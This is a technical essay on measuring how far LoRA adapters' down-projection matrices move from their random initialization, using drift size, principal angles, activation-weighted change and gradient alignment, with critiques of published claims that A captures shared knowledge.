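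The correct initial matrix is easy to recognize. For a matrix with 65,536 entries, a wrong candidate's cosine with A_T is about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The correct candidate's cosine is 0.71 if ρ is 1 and 0.10 if ρ is 10, and even 0.10 is 25 standard deviations from zero. An analyst who has the code but not the seed can therefore try thousands of likely seeds and be certain about a match.

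An early checkpoint is nearly as good as the initial matrix for measuring drift. Suppose the first surviving checkpoint is from step 100 of a 1,000-step run at a constant learning rate. The drift measured from there is 95% of the full drift if A followed a random walk and 90% if A moved steadily in one direction. The shortfall will be larger if most of the learning happened at the beginning.

When a developer releases several adapters trained from the same seed, as in the design of Yin and colleagues, the average of their down-projection matrices estimates A_0. If the drifts are unrelated and equally large, averaging 27 adapters leaves a relative error of about ρ/5. Any drift the adapters share becomes part of the estimate and is missing from the measured change, so this method is better for finding how the tasks differ than what they have in common.

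If none of this is possible, the distribution of the entries gives a rough estimate of ρ. The default initialization keeps every entry within ±1/√d_in, and a small Gaussian drift pushes a fraction of about 0.23ρ of them outside that range, so if 2.3% are outside, ρ is about 0.1. The norm of the trained matrix gives a second estimate, because the norm of A_0 can be predicted to within about 0.2% for a matrix of this size. Weight decay lowers both estimates. A Gaussian initialization has no bound, so only the norm can be used.

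Singular values show whether the drift is concentrated, which the entries can't show. They measure how strongly A stretches its r main input directions, and in a random matrix they are all nearly equal. For a default A_0 with 4,096 inputs and rank 16, they should lie between about 0.54 and 0.61. A diffuse random drift with ρ = 0.3 raises them all by about 4%, while a drift of the same size in a single direction raises the largest to about 0.90. With ρ = 0.1, a single-direction drift raises the largest to 0.63, just above the expected range.

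An outlying singular value can also appear without learning. Each input moves the rows of A in that input's direction, so if the inputs share a large common component, even noisy gradients will push A along it. A row of A may also have been rescaled while B compensated, which changes the singular values of A without changing what the adapter does.

One can also compare many adapters without having any A_0. *Compress then Serve* (2024) jointly compresses a collection of adapters by exploiting the structure they share. Its method reconstructed untrained, random LoRA matrices consistently worse than trained ones, which indicates that training gives adapters some shared structure. However, adapters initialized from the same seed share A_0, so their A matrices have common structure even if none of them learned anything. Using adapters with different seeds avoids this problem.

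### What the size of the drift leaves out

Even an exact ρ depends on the scale of the initialization. PEFT's Gaussian option sets the standard deviation to 1/r, so going from rank 8 to rank 64 makes ρ eight times as large for the same absolute drift per entry. A plot of ρ against rank could therefore rise steeply even if the entries drifted equally at every rank. Reporting the absolute drift per entry alongside ρ would show whether this had happened.

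ρ also counts changes that B can undo. The method that Wu and colleagues propose is a good example, because it shrinks A on purpose by a small fraction at each early step. At 0.1% per step, 500 steps of shrinking alone would give a ρ of 0.39. In a finished adapter this is pure noise drift, like the shrinkage from weight decay. Yet the shrinking did affect training. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model it raised average accuracy over five question-answering datasets from 61.9% to 64.0%. So a rescaling that makes no difference to what a given adapter computes can still influence which adapter training arrives at.

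The most serious failure of ρ is that it weights all input directions equally, although a layer's inputs are not spread evenly across them. Suppose the inputs occupy only 1% of the available directions. Because A_0 is random, about 1% of its squared norm, or a tenth of its norm, lies in those directions. A drift with ρ = 0.1 that falls entirely within them would therefore contribute about as much to Ax as the original random values, yet the flattened cosine would still be 0.995 and the norm would rise by only half a percent. A drift of the same size confined to the other 99% of directions would not change Ax for these inputs.

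## Angles between the trained and the initial row space

Unlike ρ, the principal angles between the trained and initial row spaces are unaffected by changes to A that B can undo by recombining its r inputs. There are r of these angles, and they describe how far the trained row space has turned from the initial one.

*LoRA-TSD* (2026), a paper on a LoRA optimizer, gives the standard definition of principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later angle, up to the r-th, is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to all the pairs already found. For instance, two planes that meet along a line have one angle of zero and one equal to the tilt between them.

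### Computing the angles

1. Find r perpendicular rows of length 1 that span the same space as the rows of A_0, and stack them in a matrix Q_0. A QR decomposition or a singular value decomposition does this.
2. Do the same for A_T to get Q_T.
3. Compute Q_0Q_Tᵀ, which is only r × r.
4. Take its singular values s_1, …, s_r. They lie between 0 and 1 and are the cosines of the principal angles, so θ_i = arccos s_i.

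*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) includes a proof of the last step. Any unit vector in the first row space is a combination of the rows of Q_0 whose coefficients form a unit vector a, and any unit vector in the second is a combination of the rows of Q_T whose coefficients form a unit vector b. The cosine of the angle between the two is aᵀ(Q_0Q_Tᵀ)b, and its largest value is the largest singular value of Q_0Q_Tᵀ. Setting that pair of directions aside and repeating the argument gives the other angles. The proof also covers spaces of different dimensions, where the number of angles equals the dimension of the smaller space.

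Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, apply the procedure to fully fine-tuned models. They clip the singular values before taking the arccosine, because rounding can push a value slightly above 1. The number format matters more for a matrix that has hardly moved. The cosine of 3° is 0.9986, which bfloat16 rounds to 1, so the arithmetic needs at least 32 bits. For very small angles, it's safer to compute the sine instead. The sine of the largest angle is the spectral norm of what remains of Q_T after removing its component in A_0's row space.

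### Overlap and its reference points

The overlap condenses the angles into one number, the mean squared cosine:

overlap = (s_1² + … + s_r²)/r = ‖Q_0Q_Tᵀ‖_F² / r

The overlap is 1 for identical row spaces and about r/d_in for unrelated ones, or 0.004 for rank 16 and 4,096 inputs.

The ratio r/d_in is the average squared length of a fixed unit vector's projection onto a random r-dimensional subspace. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) uses the fact that this squared length has the same distribution when a random unit vector is projected onto the first r coordinates instead. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector sum to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d_in, and the sum of the first r averages r/d_in.

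At rank 16 with 4,096 inputs, the overlap of two random row spaces has a standard deviation of only about 0.0003, and even their smallest principal angle is around 83°. An overlap of 0.01 would look like zero on a plot, but it is far too high to arise by chance between two unrelated matrices.

### Row mixing and canonical correlation

Weight decay, which only shrinks A, and any invertible mixing of its rows leave every principal angle at zero.

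Ignoring these changes costs nothing when B is free to adjust. Suppose the target is a weight change Δ, A is fixed, and B is chosen to make BA as close to Δ as possible. In *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026), a short derivation gives the squared error that remains:

‖Δ‖_F² − ‖ΔP‖_F²

where P is the projection onto A's row space. Two A matrices with the same row space therefore do equally well. If Δ is the finished update B_T A_T and A is A_0, the formula gives the part of the update that A_0 cannot reproduce. As a share of the whole, this is at most the squared sine of the largest principal angle.

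Zhu and colleagues reach the same measure through canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method for comparing two sets of variables. It finds the pair of weighted sums, one from each set, that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. Here the variables are the rows of the two A matrices, and each input coordinate is one observation. The method usually subtracts each variable's mean first, but their formula omits this step, so the canonical correlations are exactly the cosines of the principal angles.

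Their "goodness of fit" divides the sum of squared cosines by the smaller of the two ranks. At equal ranks, this is the same as the overlap and the similarity score that Ban and Ji call "principal angles", so results from the two papers are on the same scale. At unequal ranks, the score for unrelated matrices is the larger rank divided by d_in. For example, unrelated rank-8 and rank-64 adapters on 4,096 inputs would score 0.016.

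### What a given ρ predicts

Suppose A_0 has r perpendicular rows, each of length a. This is nearly true of a random matrix with many more columns than rows. The Frobenius norm of A_0 is then a√r, so a drift of relative size ρ has norm ρa√r. Suppose also that the drift's rows are orthogonal to A_0's row space. A random drift has a fraction r/d_in of its squared norm inside that space.

If the drift spreads evenly over directions, it adds a new piece of length ρa to each row, and these pieces are nearly perpendicular to one another. Any combination of the rows whose squared coefficients add up to 1 then has length of about a along its old direction and ρa along a new one, so it has turned by about arctan ρ. All r angles are therefore about arctan ρ.

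Suppose instead that the whole drift points along a single new direction u. The rows may move along u by different amounts, but only one combination of rows changes. That combination keeps its length a along the old direction and gains ρa√r along u, so it turns by arctan(ρ√r). The r − 1 combinations perpendicular to it don't change, so their angles are zero.

For r = 16 and ρ = 0.3, the spread drift gives sixteen angles near 17° and an overlap of 0.92. The concentrated drift gives one angle near 50°, fifteen angles of zero, and an overlap of 0.96.

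| ρ (r = 16) | Spread drift: every angle | Spread drift: overlap | One new direction: largest angle | One new direction: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.990 | 22° | 0.991 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 0.917 | 50° | 0.963 |
| 0.7 | 35° | 0.671 | 70° | 0.945 |
| 1.0 | 45° | 0.500 | 76° | 0.941 |
| 2.0 | 63° | 0.200 | 83° | 0.938 |

The overlap is therefore higher after the concentrated change, even though that change looks more like learning. Each direction contributes only 1/r of the mean, so losing one completely can't lower a rank-16 overlap below about 0.94. For example, replacing one of the sixteen rows with an unrelated row of the same length gives an overlap of about 0.94 and a ρ of 0.35.

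With sixteen angles of 17°, a refit that uses A_0 can't reproduce about 8% of the squared update, whatever B is. With one angle of 50°, the share it can't reproduce can range from zero to 59%, depending on how heavily B relies on the turned direction. An analyst should therefore report all the angles and name the largest.

Real drift is likely to mix noise with signal. Suppose ρ is 0.7, roughly the random-walk estimate for 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.0002, and 5% of the squared drift lies along one learned direction. Fifteen of the sixteen angles will then be near 34° and the last near 43°. The overlap will be 0.673, compared with 0.671 for pure noise, which is too small a difference to notice. The larger angle stands out, however, because noise alone would scatter the angles by only two or three degrees.

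Comparing the overlap with the flattened cosine from the size tests gives a further check. For spread drift, the overlap equals the square of that cosine, since both are 1/(1 + ρ²). If the overlap is clearly higher than the squared cosine, either part of the drift only mixed or rescaled the rows, or the drift is concentrated. The angles distinguish these cases, because mixing or rescaling leaves them all small for the given ρ, while concentrated drift leaves a few of them large.

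### Crossing seeds with tasks

Angles can also be used to compare two trained adapters. Zhu and colleagues introduced the design that most later work follows. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model, on tasks from GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tests. In the first set of runs, they trained only on judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, using five random seeds. In the second, they started every run from the same initial matrices and varied the task across four options: paraphrase, entailment, sentence similarity and grammatical acceptability. In the third, they varied both the task and the seed.

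Trained A matrices that started from the same A_0 were similar, even though they were trained on different tasks. Those that started from different seeds were dissimilar, even on the same task. The B matrices, by contrast, were similar across seeds on the paraphrase task and dissimilar across tasks.

Ban and Ji repeated the comparison on the larger LLaMA2-7B, using the classification and summarization parts of Dolly-15K as the two tasks. Again the A matrices were highly similar with a shared seed and showed little similarity without one, whether or not the task was the same. Unlike those of Zhu and colleagues, the B matrices kept some similarity even when both the task and the seed changed. This may be because the two parts of Dolly-15K have more in common than the GLUE tasks do.

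The results for B are a useful control because they show that the measure can detect common learning across seeds. But B starts at zero, whereas a trained A has a random component that can obscure what it learned, so the different-seed comparison could miss common learning in A.

If two rank-16 adapters with different seeds have each turned one direction by 50° towards the same learned direction u, each row space contains a vector with a cosine of 0.77 with u, and these two vectors have a cosine of about 0.59 with each other. The square of that cosine adds only 0.02 to the overlap, raising it from 0.004 to about 0.026, which looks like zero on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. But the smallest principal angle between the two spaces would be 54°, whereas between unrelated spaces it is never much below 83°. Both papers plot the overlap layer by layer. They show convincingly that the seed explains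 most of A's position, but a learned direction or two could easily go unnoticed where the overlap looks like zero.

Zhu and colleagues also reversed the initialization, starting A at zero and B at random. They report that the differences between the two matrices reversed too. This is strong evidence that a trained matrix reflects the seed because it started out random, not because it is next to the input. Adapters can also stay close to starting values that aren't random. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of Zhang and colleagues, an adapter that started at the trailing singular vectors of W_0 stayed close to them, as did the one that started at the leading vectors.

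In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the angles during training and found the same reversal. They trained rank-16 adapters for eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems, at four learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005. They measured overlap using the singular vectors of BA. The right singular vectors span A's row space, and the left singular vectors span B's column space. Because BA is zero at the start of training, they compared each checkpoint with step 5.

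The space of the matrix that started at zero (left for B, right for A) generally rotated more than the other matrix's space. At small learning rates, this space rotated much faster under reinforcement learning than under supervised training, and the gap narrowed as the learning rate rose.

Step size alone would produce much of the left-right contrast, because the matrix that started at zero is still tiny at step 5 and turns easily. On a layer with 2,048 inputs, 100 random-walk updates at a learning rate of 0.00005 would turn the default A_0 by about 2°. At 0.005, the highest rate that Liu and colleagues tried, the same walk would turn it by about 76°. A claim that A keeps its initial row space therefore applies to a particular training run and should include the learning rate.

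### Shared knowledge or a shared seed

The seed-by-task results are relevant to a dispute about adapters that share one A among several tasks or users. In *HydraLoRA*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained separate LLaMA2-7B adapters on three parts of Dolly-15K: summarization, question answering from a given text, and information extraction. They plotted the weights with t-SNE, which places similar high-dimensional points close together on a flat map. The A matrices from the three tasks overlap on the map, while the B matrices are easy to tell apart. Tian and colleagues concluded that A tends to capture what the tasks have in common and B what distinguishes them. They then designed an adapter with one shared A and several B matrices.

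The caption of Tian and colleagues' map gives one random seed, 42. If all three runs drew the same A_0 in each layer, the tasks should overlap on a map of near neighbours even if training changed A in unrelated ways. With unrelated drifts of ρ = 0.3, the A matrices of two tasks in the same layer lie 0.42 of A_0's norm apart, while A matrices from two different layers of the same width lie 1.48 apart. Matrices that start out identical can only move apart, yet Tian and colleagues describe the A matrices as converging. They also call the contrast between A and B an artifact of the initialization schemes, which nearly concedes that the overlap comes from a shared A_0.

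*Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) applies a similar idea to federated learning, in which several clients train on private data and exchange only model weights through a server. In its method, FedSA-LoRA, the server averages the clients' A matrices while each client keeps its own B. *Stabilized Fine-Tuning with LoRA in Federated Learning* (2026) describes the method's underlying hypothesis that A encodes general knowledge and B encodes client-specific knowledge. In the supporting experiment, which fine-tuned RoBERTa on GLUE's entailment task, the clients' A matrices were similar but not identical. A comparison with the initial A confirmed that training had updated them, but it doesn't show whether the similarity comes from those updates or from the initial A.

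Ban and Ji attribute the similarity between trained A matrices to their initialization. They split Dolly-15K between two simulated clients with 1,493 examples each and different kinds of task. The clients' A matrices were similar if they shared an initialization and dissimilar if they didn't.

This shows where most of the similarity comes from, but the clients' A matrices could still have learned something in common. A better test would compare the overlap between two same-seed adapters with the overlap expected from unrelated drifts. If both drifts are spread out and unrelated, the overlap between the adapters is about the product of their overlaps with A_0. Two adapters that each have an overlap of 0.917 with A_0 should then have an overlap of 0.84 with each other. If their drifts had a cosine of 0.5, the overlap would be 0.92, and if the drifts were identical, it would be 1. Any excess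 over the product measures common movement, which may reflect similar inputs rather than shared knowledge.

The performance of these methods also doesn't show whether A holds common knowledge or is an interchangeable random projection. Tian and colleagues got 47.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from their shared-A design and 45.5% from ordinary LoRA with the same number of trained parameters. Sharing A would work just as well in either case, because if random projections were interchangeable, one would be enough.

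Ban and Ji ran a more direct comparison. They had eight clients each train LLaMA2-7B on one language task, then tested every client on all eight. Clients that shared B averaged 66.3 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and clients that shared A averaged 44.3. This is good evidence that B transfers skills better. But a client that keeps its own B has never trained it on the other seven tasks, so the client would probably do badly on them even if the shared A had useful features for all eight.

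On the clients' own tasks the gap was much smaller. FedSA-LoRA, which shares A, scored 81.2, compared with 82.5 for sharing B and 79.7 for training each client alone. Sharing A therefore seems to have helped a little, which is hard to explain if the trained A matrices contain nothing beyond their random initialization. Averaging might also help by cancelling some of the noise in each client's drift.

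In another experiment, Ban and Ji trained a shared A on a commonsense-reasoning dataset. Its gradient was close to zero, and gradients arriving through different B matrices often pointed in opposing directions. They call this "lazy learning". Under Adam, a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean a small step, but conflicting gradients make it harder for A to build up a consistent change.

Malekmohammadi and colleagues drew a new random A in every federated round. Their method still scored higher than FedSA-LoRA, which was the weakest method in their comparison when only some clients took part in each round. Good results evidently didn't require A to retain common knowledge from round to round. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of A, because their method also combines the clients' B matrices and FedSA-LoRA doesn't.

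Recent work still interprets similar A matrices as evidence of shared knowledge. *CF-LoRA* (2026) trained twelve clients from the same initial LoRA parameters on differently skewed samples of a sentiment dataset. As the data became more uneven, the clients' B matrices spread apart while their A matrices stayed comparatively close, and the paper concludes that A mainly captures general information. Like the earlier comparison, this one has no runs from different seeds, so it can't separate the effect of learning from that of initialization.

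*MASA* (2025) instead compares the outputs Ax in neighbouring layers of a fine-tuned model. It uses centred kernel alignment, which measures whether inputs with similar outputs in one layer also have similar outputs in another. The outputs Ax scored higher across layers than the full adapter outputs BAx, and *MASA* takes this as a sign that A learns representations that generalize across layers. However, a random projection roughly preserves the similarities among its inputs, and neighbouring Transformer layers receive similar inputs. Untrained A matrices might therefore score nearly as high, which would be easy to test.

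### Higher ranks

The overlap becomes harder to interpret as the rank grows, because its chance level, r/d_in, rises. With 4,096 inputs, the chance level is 0.004 at rank 16 and 0.063 at rank 256, where the smallest angle between two unrelated row spaces is about 61°. Once r exceeds half of d_in, the two spaces must share some directions. For example, at rank 512 on a layer with 896 inputs, at least 128 angles are zero for any two matrices. Subtracting r/d_in from the overlap and dividing by 1 − r/d_in resets the chance level to zero.

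The mean also becomes less sensitive to any one direction as the rank grows. Under the default initialization, the typical length of A_0's rows doesn't depend on the rank, so a learned movement that turns one direction by 50° at rank 16 also turns it by about 50° at rank 256. But the overlap is 0.963 at rank 16 and 0.998 at rank 256. The largest angle avoids this problem but needs its own noise estimate. Large random matrices stretch some directions more than others, so at rank 256 a spread drift with ρ = 0.3 produces angles from roughly 12° to 24° instead of angles all close to 17°. A few trials, each adding random drift of the measured size to the real A_0, show what range to expect.

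High-rank adapters also leave much of their rank nearly unused. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa. They measured the effective rank of the trained updates, which is the number of equally strong components that would have the same spread as the actual ones. It was 145 at a configured rank of 256, 265 at 512 and 361 at 896. The overlap weights every direction in the row space equally, so at high rank it largely reflects directions that B hardly uses.

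One remedy is to take the right singular vectors of B_T A_T, strongest first, and project each onto A_0's row space. The squared length of the projection is 1 if the vector was already in that row space and about 1/(1 + ρ²) if A has only undergone spread drift. A strong component with a much lower value relies on a direction that training added to A. How much that direction matters also depends on the inputs, which none of these angles reflect. In *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026), for example, the row spaces of most groups of layers in a 7-billion-parameter model captured more of the layers' activation energy during training than at initialization.

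## Alignment of the change with activations and gradients

Principal angles take no account of the layer's inputs. To judge what drift does to an adapter, we need to know how much it changes the r numbers in Ax on the inputs the layer actually gets. The activation-weighted change measures this:

ρ_S = ‖(A_T − A_0)S^½‖_F / ‖A_0S^½‖_F

Here S is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs, and S^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is S. Computing S^½ is unnecessary, because ‖DS^½‖_F² equals the average of ‖Dx‖² for any matrix D. An analyst can run a few thousand tokens through the model, record the layer's inputs, and divide the root-mean-square norm of A_Tx − A_0x by that of A_0x. Both matrices must be applied to the same recorded inputs, because adapters in earlier layers change the inputs to later layers.

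If the drift spreads evenly over input directions, ρ_S is about equal to ρ. If ρ_S is well above ρ, the drift is larger along directions with strong activations, and if ρ_S is well below ρ, the drift is smaller along them.

### How much concentration can magnify a small drift

In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a random A_0 spreads its norm over all 4,096 directions, so only about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of it acts on a typical input x. If a drift with ρ = 0.3 spreads in the same way, the same fraction of its norm acts on x, so it changes Ax by about 30%.

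If the whole drift lies along x, all of its norm acts on this input, and the change in Ax is about ρ√d_in times the original response. With ρ = 0.3 and √d_in = 64, that is about 19 times. Even with ρ = 0.02, the change is 1.3 times the original response. The response then more than doubles if the change points the same way as A_0x, and grows by about 60% if the change is perpendicular to it.

| Drift (r = 16, d_in = 4,096) | ρ | Flattened cosine with A_0 | Change in Ax, relative to A_0x | Share of x's squared length inside A's row space |
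|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4% |
| Spread evenly | 0.3 | 0.958 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| All along x | 0.02 | 0.9998 | 1.3 | about 1% |
| All along x | 0.3 | 0.958 | 19 | 59% |

The size tests would miss the drift in the third row, and so would the principal angles, the largest of which is below 5°.

A real layer receives many inputs, so the average effect is smaller. If the drift lies along the strongest direction of S, which holds a fraction f of the total activation energy (the average squared length of the inputs), then ρ_S = ρ√(f·d_in). With f = 0.4, ρ_S is about 40 times ρ.

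### Captured activation energy

ρ_S has one of ρ's faults, which is that it counts any mixing or rescaling of A's rows that B could undo. The captured activation energy doesn't. Let Q have r perpendicular rows of length 1 that span the row space of A. The share of activation energy inside that space is

tr(QSQᵀ) / tr(S)

A random row space captures a fraction r/d_in of the trace of S on average. The best possible row space is spanned by the r leading eigenvectors of S, and the fraction it captures is the sum of the r largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

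These two reference points can be far apart. In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) studied BERT-base, a language model whose layers are 768 numbers wide. A random rank-8 subspace captures about 1% of the energy, while the eight leading directions hold between 38% and 46% of the variance at the [CLS] token, the position BERT uses for classification. They subtracted the mean input first, so these figures describe the covariance, not S. A trained A that captured 5% would be far above chance but still well short of the best subspace.

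The actual A_0 is a better baseline than r/d_in, which is the average over random draws. When one direction dominates S, the energy that a random rank-16 matrix captures varies from draw to draw by about 35% of its average, so an apparent rise from 0.4% to 0.5% could be due to the initial draw rather than to training.

The best subspace is also hard to estimate from a small sample. In tests on BERT activations, Subedi and colleagues found that the estimate deteriorated quickly once the layer's width was about ten times the number of examples, which would be around 400 examples for a width of 4,096. An analyst should find the leading directions on one sample of inputs and measure the captured energy on another, because directions fitted to a sample capture a larger share of its energy than they would of new inputs' energy.

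The expected size of B's first gradient is proportional to the energy that A_0 captures, according to a result from the work on EVA (a non-random initialization) that He et al. report. An A_0 whose directions capture more energy therefore lets B learn faster at first. But scaling up A_0 or raising B's learning rate can also speed B up, so the faster start is not strong evidence that the task needs those particular directions.

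Strong activations aren't necessarily informative either. Subedi and colleagues replace S with a matrix built from the differences between the average inputs of each class. A random rank-8 subspace captures about 1% of this between-class signal too, while the leading activation directions captured up to 84% on the best-aligned task. Their method starts A in those leading directions, and across seven classification tasks, its gain over ordinary LoRA had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of the signal they captured. This measure is closer to what "matched to the task" should mean, but it needs discrete labels, so it can't be used for open-ended text.

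They also say that A's initial row space changes slowly, and that A's norm stayed within 5% of its starting value early in their classification runs. Like other norm comparisons, this is weak evidence, because a 5% increase is compatible with a ρ of 0.32, which at rank 8 could turn one direction of the row space by 42°.

Neither activation measure accounts for B. In *TaRA*, Kim and Park (2026) approximate the loss near the pretrained weights by a quadratic and find that a weight change ΔW alters the gradient by roughly Σ_G ΔW Σ_X, where Σ_X is proportional to S and Σ_G is the corresponding matrix for the gradients at the layer's output. This supports weighting drift by S. It also implies that drift matters little if B maps it to outputs that don't affect the loss, or if the drifted rows have small coefficients in B. Multiplying the drift by B_T before taking norms reduces the contribution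 of rows with small coefficients. Apart from the constant s, the result is the size of what Liao and Yu call the learned signal, and it still includes drift that a refitted B could replace.

### The adapter's response to the average input

The inputs to a layer usually have something in common. Let μ be their mean and C their covariance. Then S = C + μμᵀ, and the average squared response to any drift D splits in the same way:

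average of ‖Dx‖² = ‖Dμ‖² + ‖DC^½‖_F²

The ‖Dμ‖² term is the same for every input, and it may well be the larger of the two, based on results from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for 18 language models on 17 question-answering and classification tasks and 9 behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input. For each adapted matrix, they split the adapter's output ΔWx into a constant vector ΔWμ and a remainder ΔW(x − μ), with x and μ taken at the last token of the prompt. The constant vector accounted for 89% of the output's energy on average, with a median of 98% on the tasks. Its share was above 99% in the earliest layers and fell to around 85% in some of the last ones.

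Replacing each finished adapter's output with its constant vector at every token kept 85% of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning on the tasks. Subtracting the constant vector kept 61%, and two other ways of removing it kept 84% and 75%. So the constant vector is enough for most of the gain, but usually not essential. The behaviours depended on it more, and removing it kept only 33% of the gain on the four that were styles or personas.

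The constant vector is sBAμ, so A contributes to it only through the r numbers in Aμ. A random A_0 already gives some nonzero response A_0μ, and B can turn that into any constant output it likes. The cost is some leakage, because the combination of rows that responds to μ also responds to the ways in which individual inputs differ from it. If the mean holds a share m of the input energy and the rest spreads evenly, the energy of the leakage relative to the constant is

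(1 − m) / (m·r)

With m = 0.8 and r = 8, this is about 3%. An adapter that only needs to add a constant vector can use almost any random A.

Two other results from Gröger and colleagues support this. They trained a "shift adapter", which has no A and only adds one learned vector per layer. Its accuracy averaged 74.6% across the tasks and models, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% for the unadapted models. They also tested LoRA adapters with random, untrained A and B. On the tasks, these moved the hidden states of different inputs in much the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.84 to their common direction, not far below the 0.91 for trained adapters. But that common direction had a cosine of only 0.06 with the trained shift vector, compared with 0.64 for trained LoRA. The uniformity therefore comes largely from the similarity of the inputs. Training still has to find the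 right output direction, which B determines within each adapted matrix.

This makes a large ρ_S harder to interpret. If training increases A's response to the mean μ tenfold, ρ_S can become enormous, even though B could have produced nearly the same constant vector from A_0μ. Most of such a change is noise drift. An analyst should report the change in the response to the mean, ‖(A_T − A_0)μ‖/‖A_0μ‖, separately from the change in the response to differences between inputs, which is computed by replacing S with C in ρ_S. A large change in the response to differences is a much better reason to suspect functional change.

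An adapter may also need to respond differently to different inputs. When Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to memorise an arbitrary lookup table, the constant vector alone kept 76% of the gain with 100 entries and 14% with 500. A constant vector can store only a limited number of new facts, so the adapter needs input-dependent changes to store more. I expect a learned A to matter more when there are many facts to store, but they measured the product BA, so their results don't separate A's contribution from B's.

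The choice of tokens matters too. Estimating the mean over the whole prompt instead of at its last token reduced the share of the gain that the constant vector kept on the tasks from 85% to 70%. In a test on six tasks and behaviours, adapters active only while the model processed the prompt kept 83% of their gain, compared with 12% for adapters active only while it generated the answer. An S averaged over all tokens, most of them generated, could therefore give the most weight to tokens where the adapter contributes least to the gain. Few prompts are needed to estimate the mean, since ten gave a vector with a cosine of 0.988 to the estimate from 200.

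### Alignment with the full gradient

Activations show which directions a layer uses, but not which ones would reduce the loss. The full gradient G brings in the loss. Its right singular vectors are input directions, ordered by how strongly the gradient acts on them. Put the leading k of them in the columns of V_k. The gradient alignment of the drift is

‖(A_T − A_0)V_k‖_F² / ‖A_T − A_0‖_F²

or the share of the squared drift inside those k directions. Drift unrelated to the gradient scores about k/d_in, which is 0.4% for k = 16 and 4,096 inputs.

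G can be computed at the start of training, before the adapter has influenced it, but He and Fan (2026) argue in *LoRA-GA²* that this misses directions that persist later. Their method trains the full weights for 64 steps, averages the gradients from those steps, restores the original weights and then begins LoRA training. The averaged gradient is a sensible reference for drift that built up over many steps. Their theoretical argument for it is less convincing because it uses the loss ½‖W − W*‖², where W* is the best weight matrix. On this loss, the first gradient already points exactly along the line to W*, so later gradients can improve on its direction only when the loss has a more complicated shape.

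Measurements suggest that the directions of real gradients change during training. In *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization*, Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the full gradient at each of 50 optimizer steps while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on mathematics problems. For each of six attention projections, they kept the gradient's eight leading singular directions and compared them between every pair of steps. These directions were relatively similar among early steps, but much less similar in many pairs involving later steps. The paper shows the results as heat maps without listing the values.

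Some of this may be sampling noise, because gradients from two batches can have different leading directions even at identical weights, especially late in training, when the average gradient is small. Comparing two batches at the same step would show how much is noise. Ouyang and colleagues do give other evidence that old directions become less useful. They tested Fira, a training method that projects gradients onto leading directions and recomputes these directions at intervals. Recomputing them every 50 steps instead of every 200 raised average accuracy on mathematics problems from 65.2% to 67.4%.

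A's row space moves more gradually. In *SDS-LoRA* (2026), a LoRA variant, the directions spanned by A and B had a cosine close to 1 from one step to the next, except in the first few iterations. But even a cosine of 0.9999 per step is a turn of 0.8°, and 1,000 such turns in random directions would add up to about 26°. Because A's drift accumulates many gradients, it may align poorly with any single one even if every step was useful. Gradients averaged over several stretches of training give a fairer comparison.

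The training method also affects how much of the gradient persists. To find out why adapter subspaces had rotated faster under reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues changed supervised training into reinforcement learning one component at a time. The fast rotation appeared when they subtracted the average reward for a prompt from the reward of each response. In their theoretical model, which uses SGD, this subtraction removes much of the gradient that responses to the same prompt share, so gradient noise has more influence on the adapter's directions. With the usual initialization, the extra rotation was mainly in B's space, so this is only indirect evidence about A. Even so, faster rotation of a subspace does not show that an adapter has learned more.

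Computing G on the training data makes the test partly circular. The gradient of A is sBᵀG, so each of its rows is a linear combination of the rows of G. Under SGD without weight decay, A therefore drifts only along directions spanned by the rows of the training gradients. Computing G on held-out examples from the same task avoids this, because there is no particular reason to expect drift that fits only the training examples to align with gradients from new ones.

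Even a held-out gradient can be misleading when the inputs have a large mean μ. G is the average of δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient at the layer's output, so it contains the term δ̄μᵀ, where δ̄ is the average of δ. If μ is large and δ̄ isn't close to zero, G's leading right singular vector will be nearly parallel to μ whatever the task is. In *LoRA-DA*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize methods that take A's starting directions from raw gradients, because the inputs to Transformer layers are far from evenly spread. They multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. In Kim and Park's approximation, the input side of that correction is S⁻¹, so the right singular vectors of GS⁻¹ would be a better reference, provided the analyst adds a small constant to the diagonal of S before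 inverting it.

The alignment score also ignores sign, so drift that raises the loss can score as high as drift that lowers it. The inner product of A_T − A_0 with the gradient of the held-out loss with respect to A keeps the sign. A negative value means that moving a little further along the drift would reduce the held-out loss.

### Why useless drift aligns too

These alignments are not good evidence of learning by themselves. Each gradient of A is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, so A tends to drift towards directions with strong activations even if the weights in that sum are pure noise.

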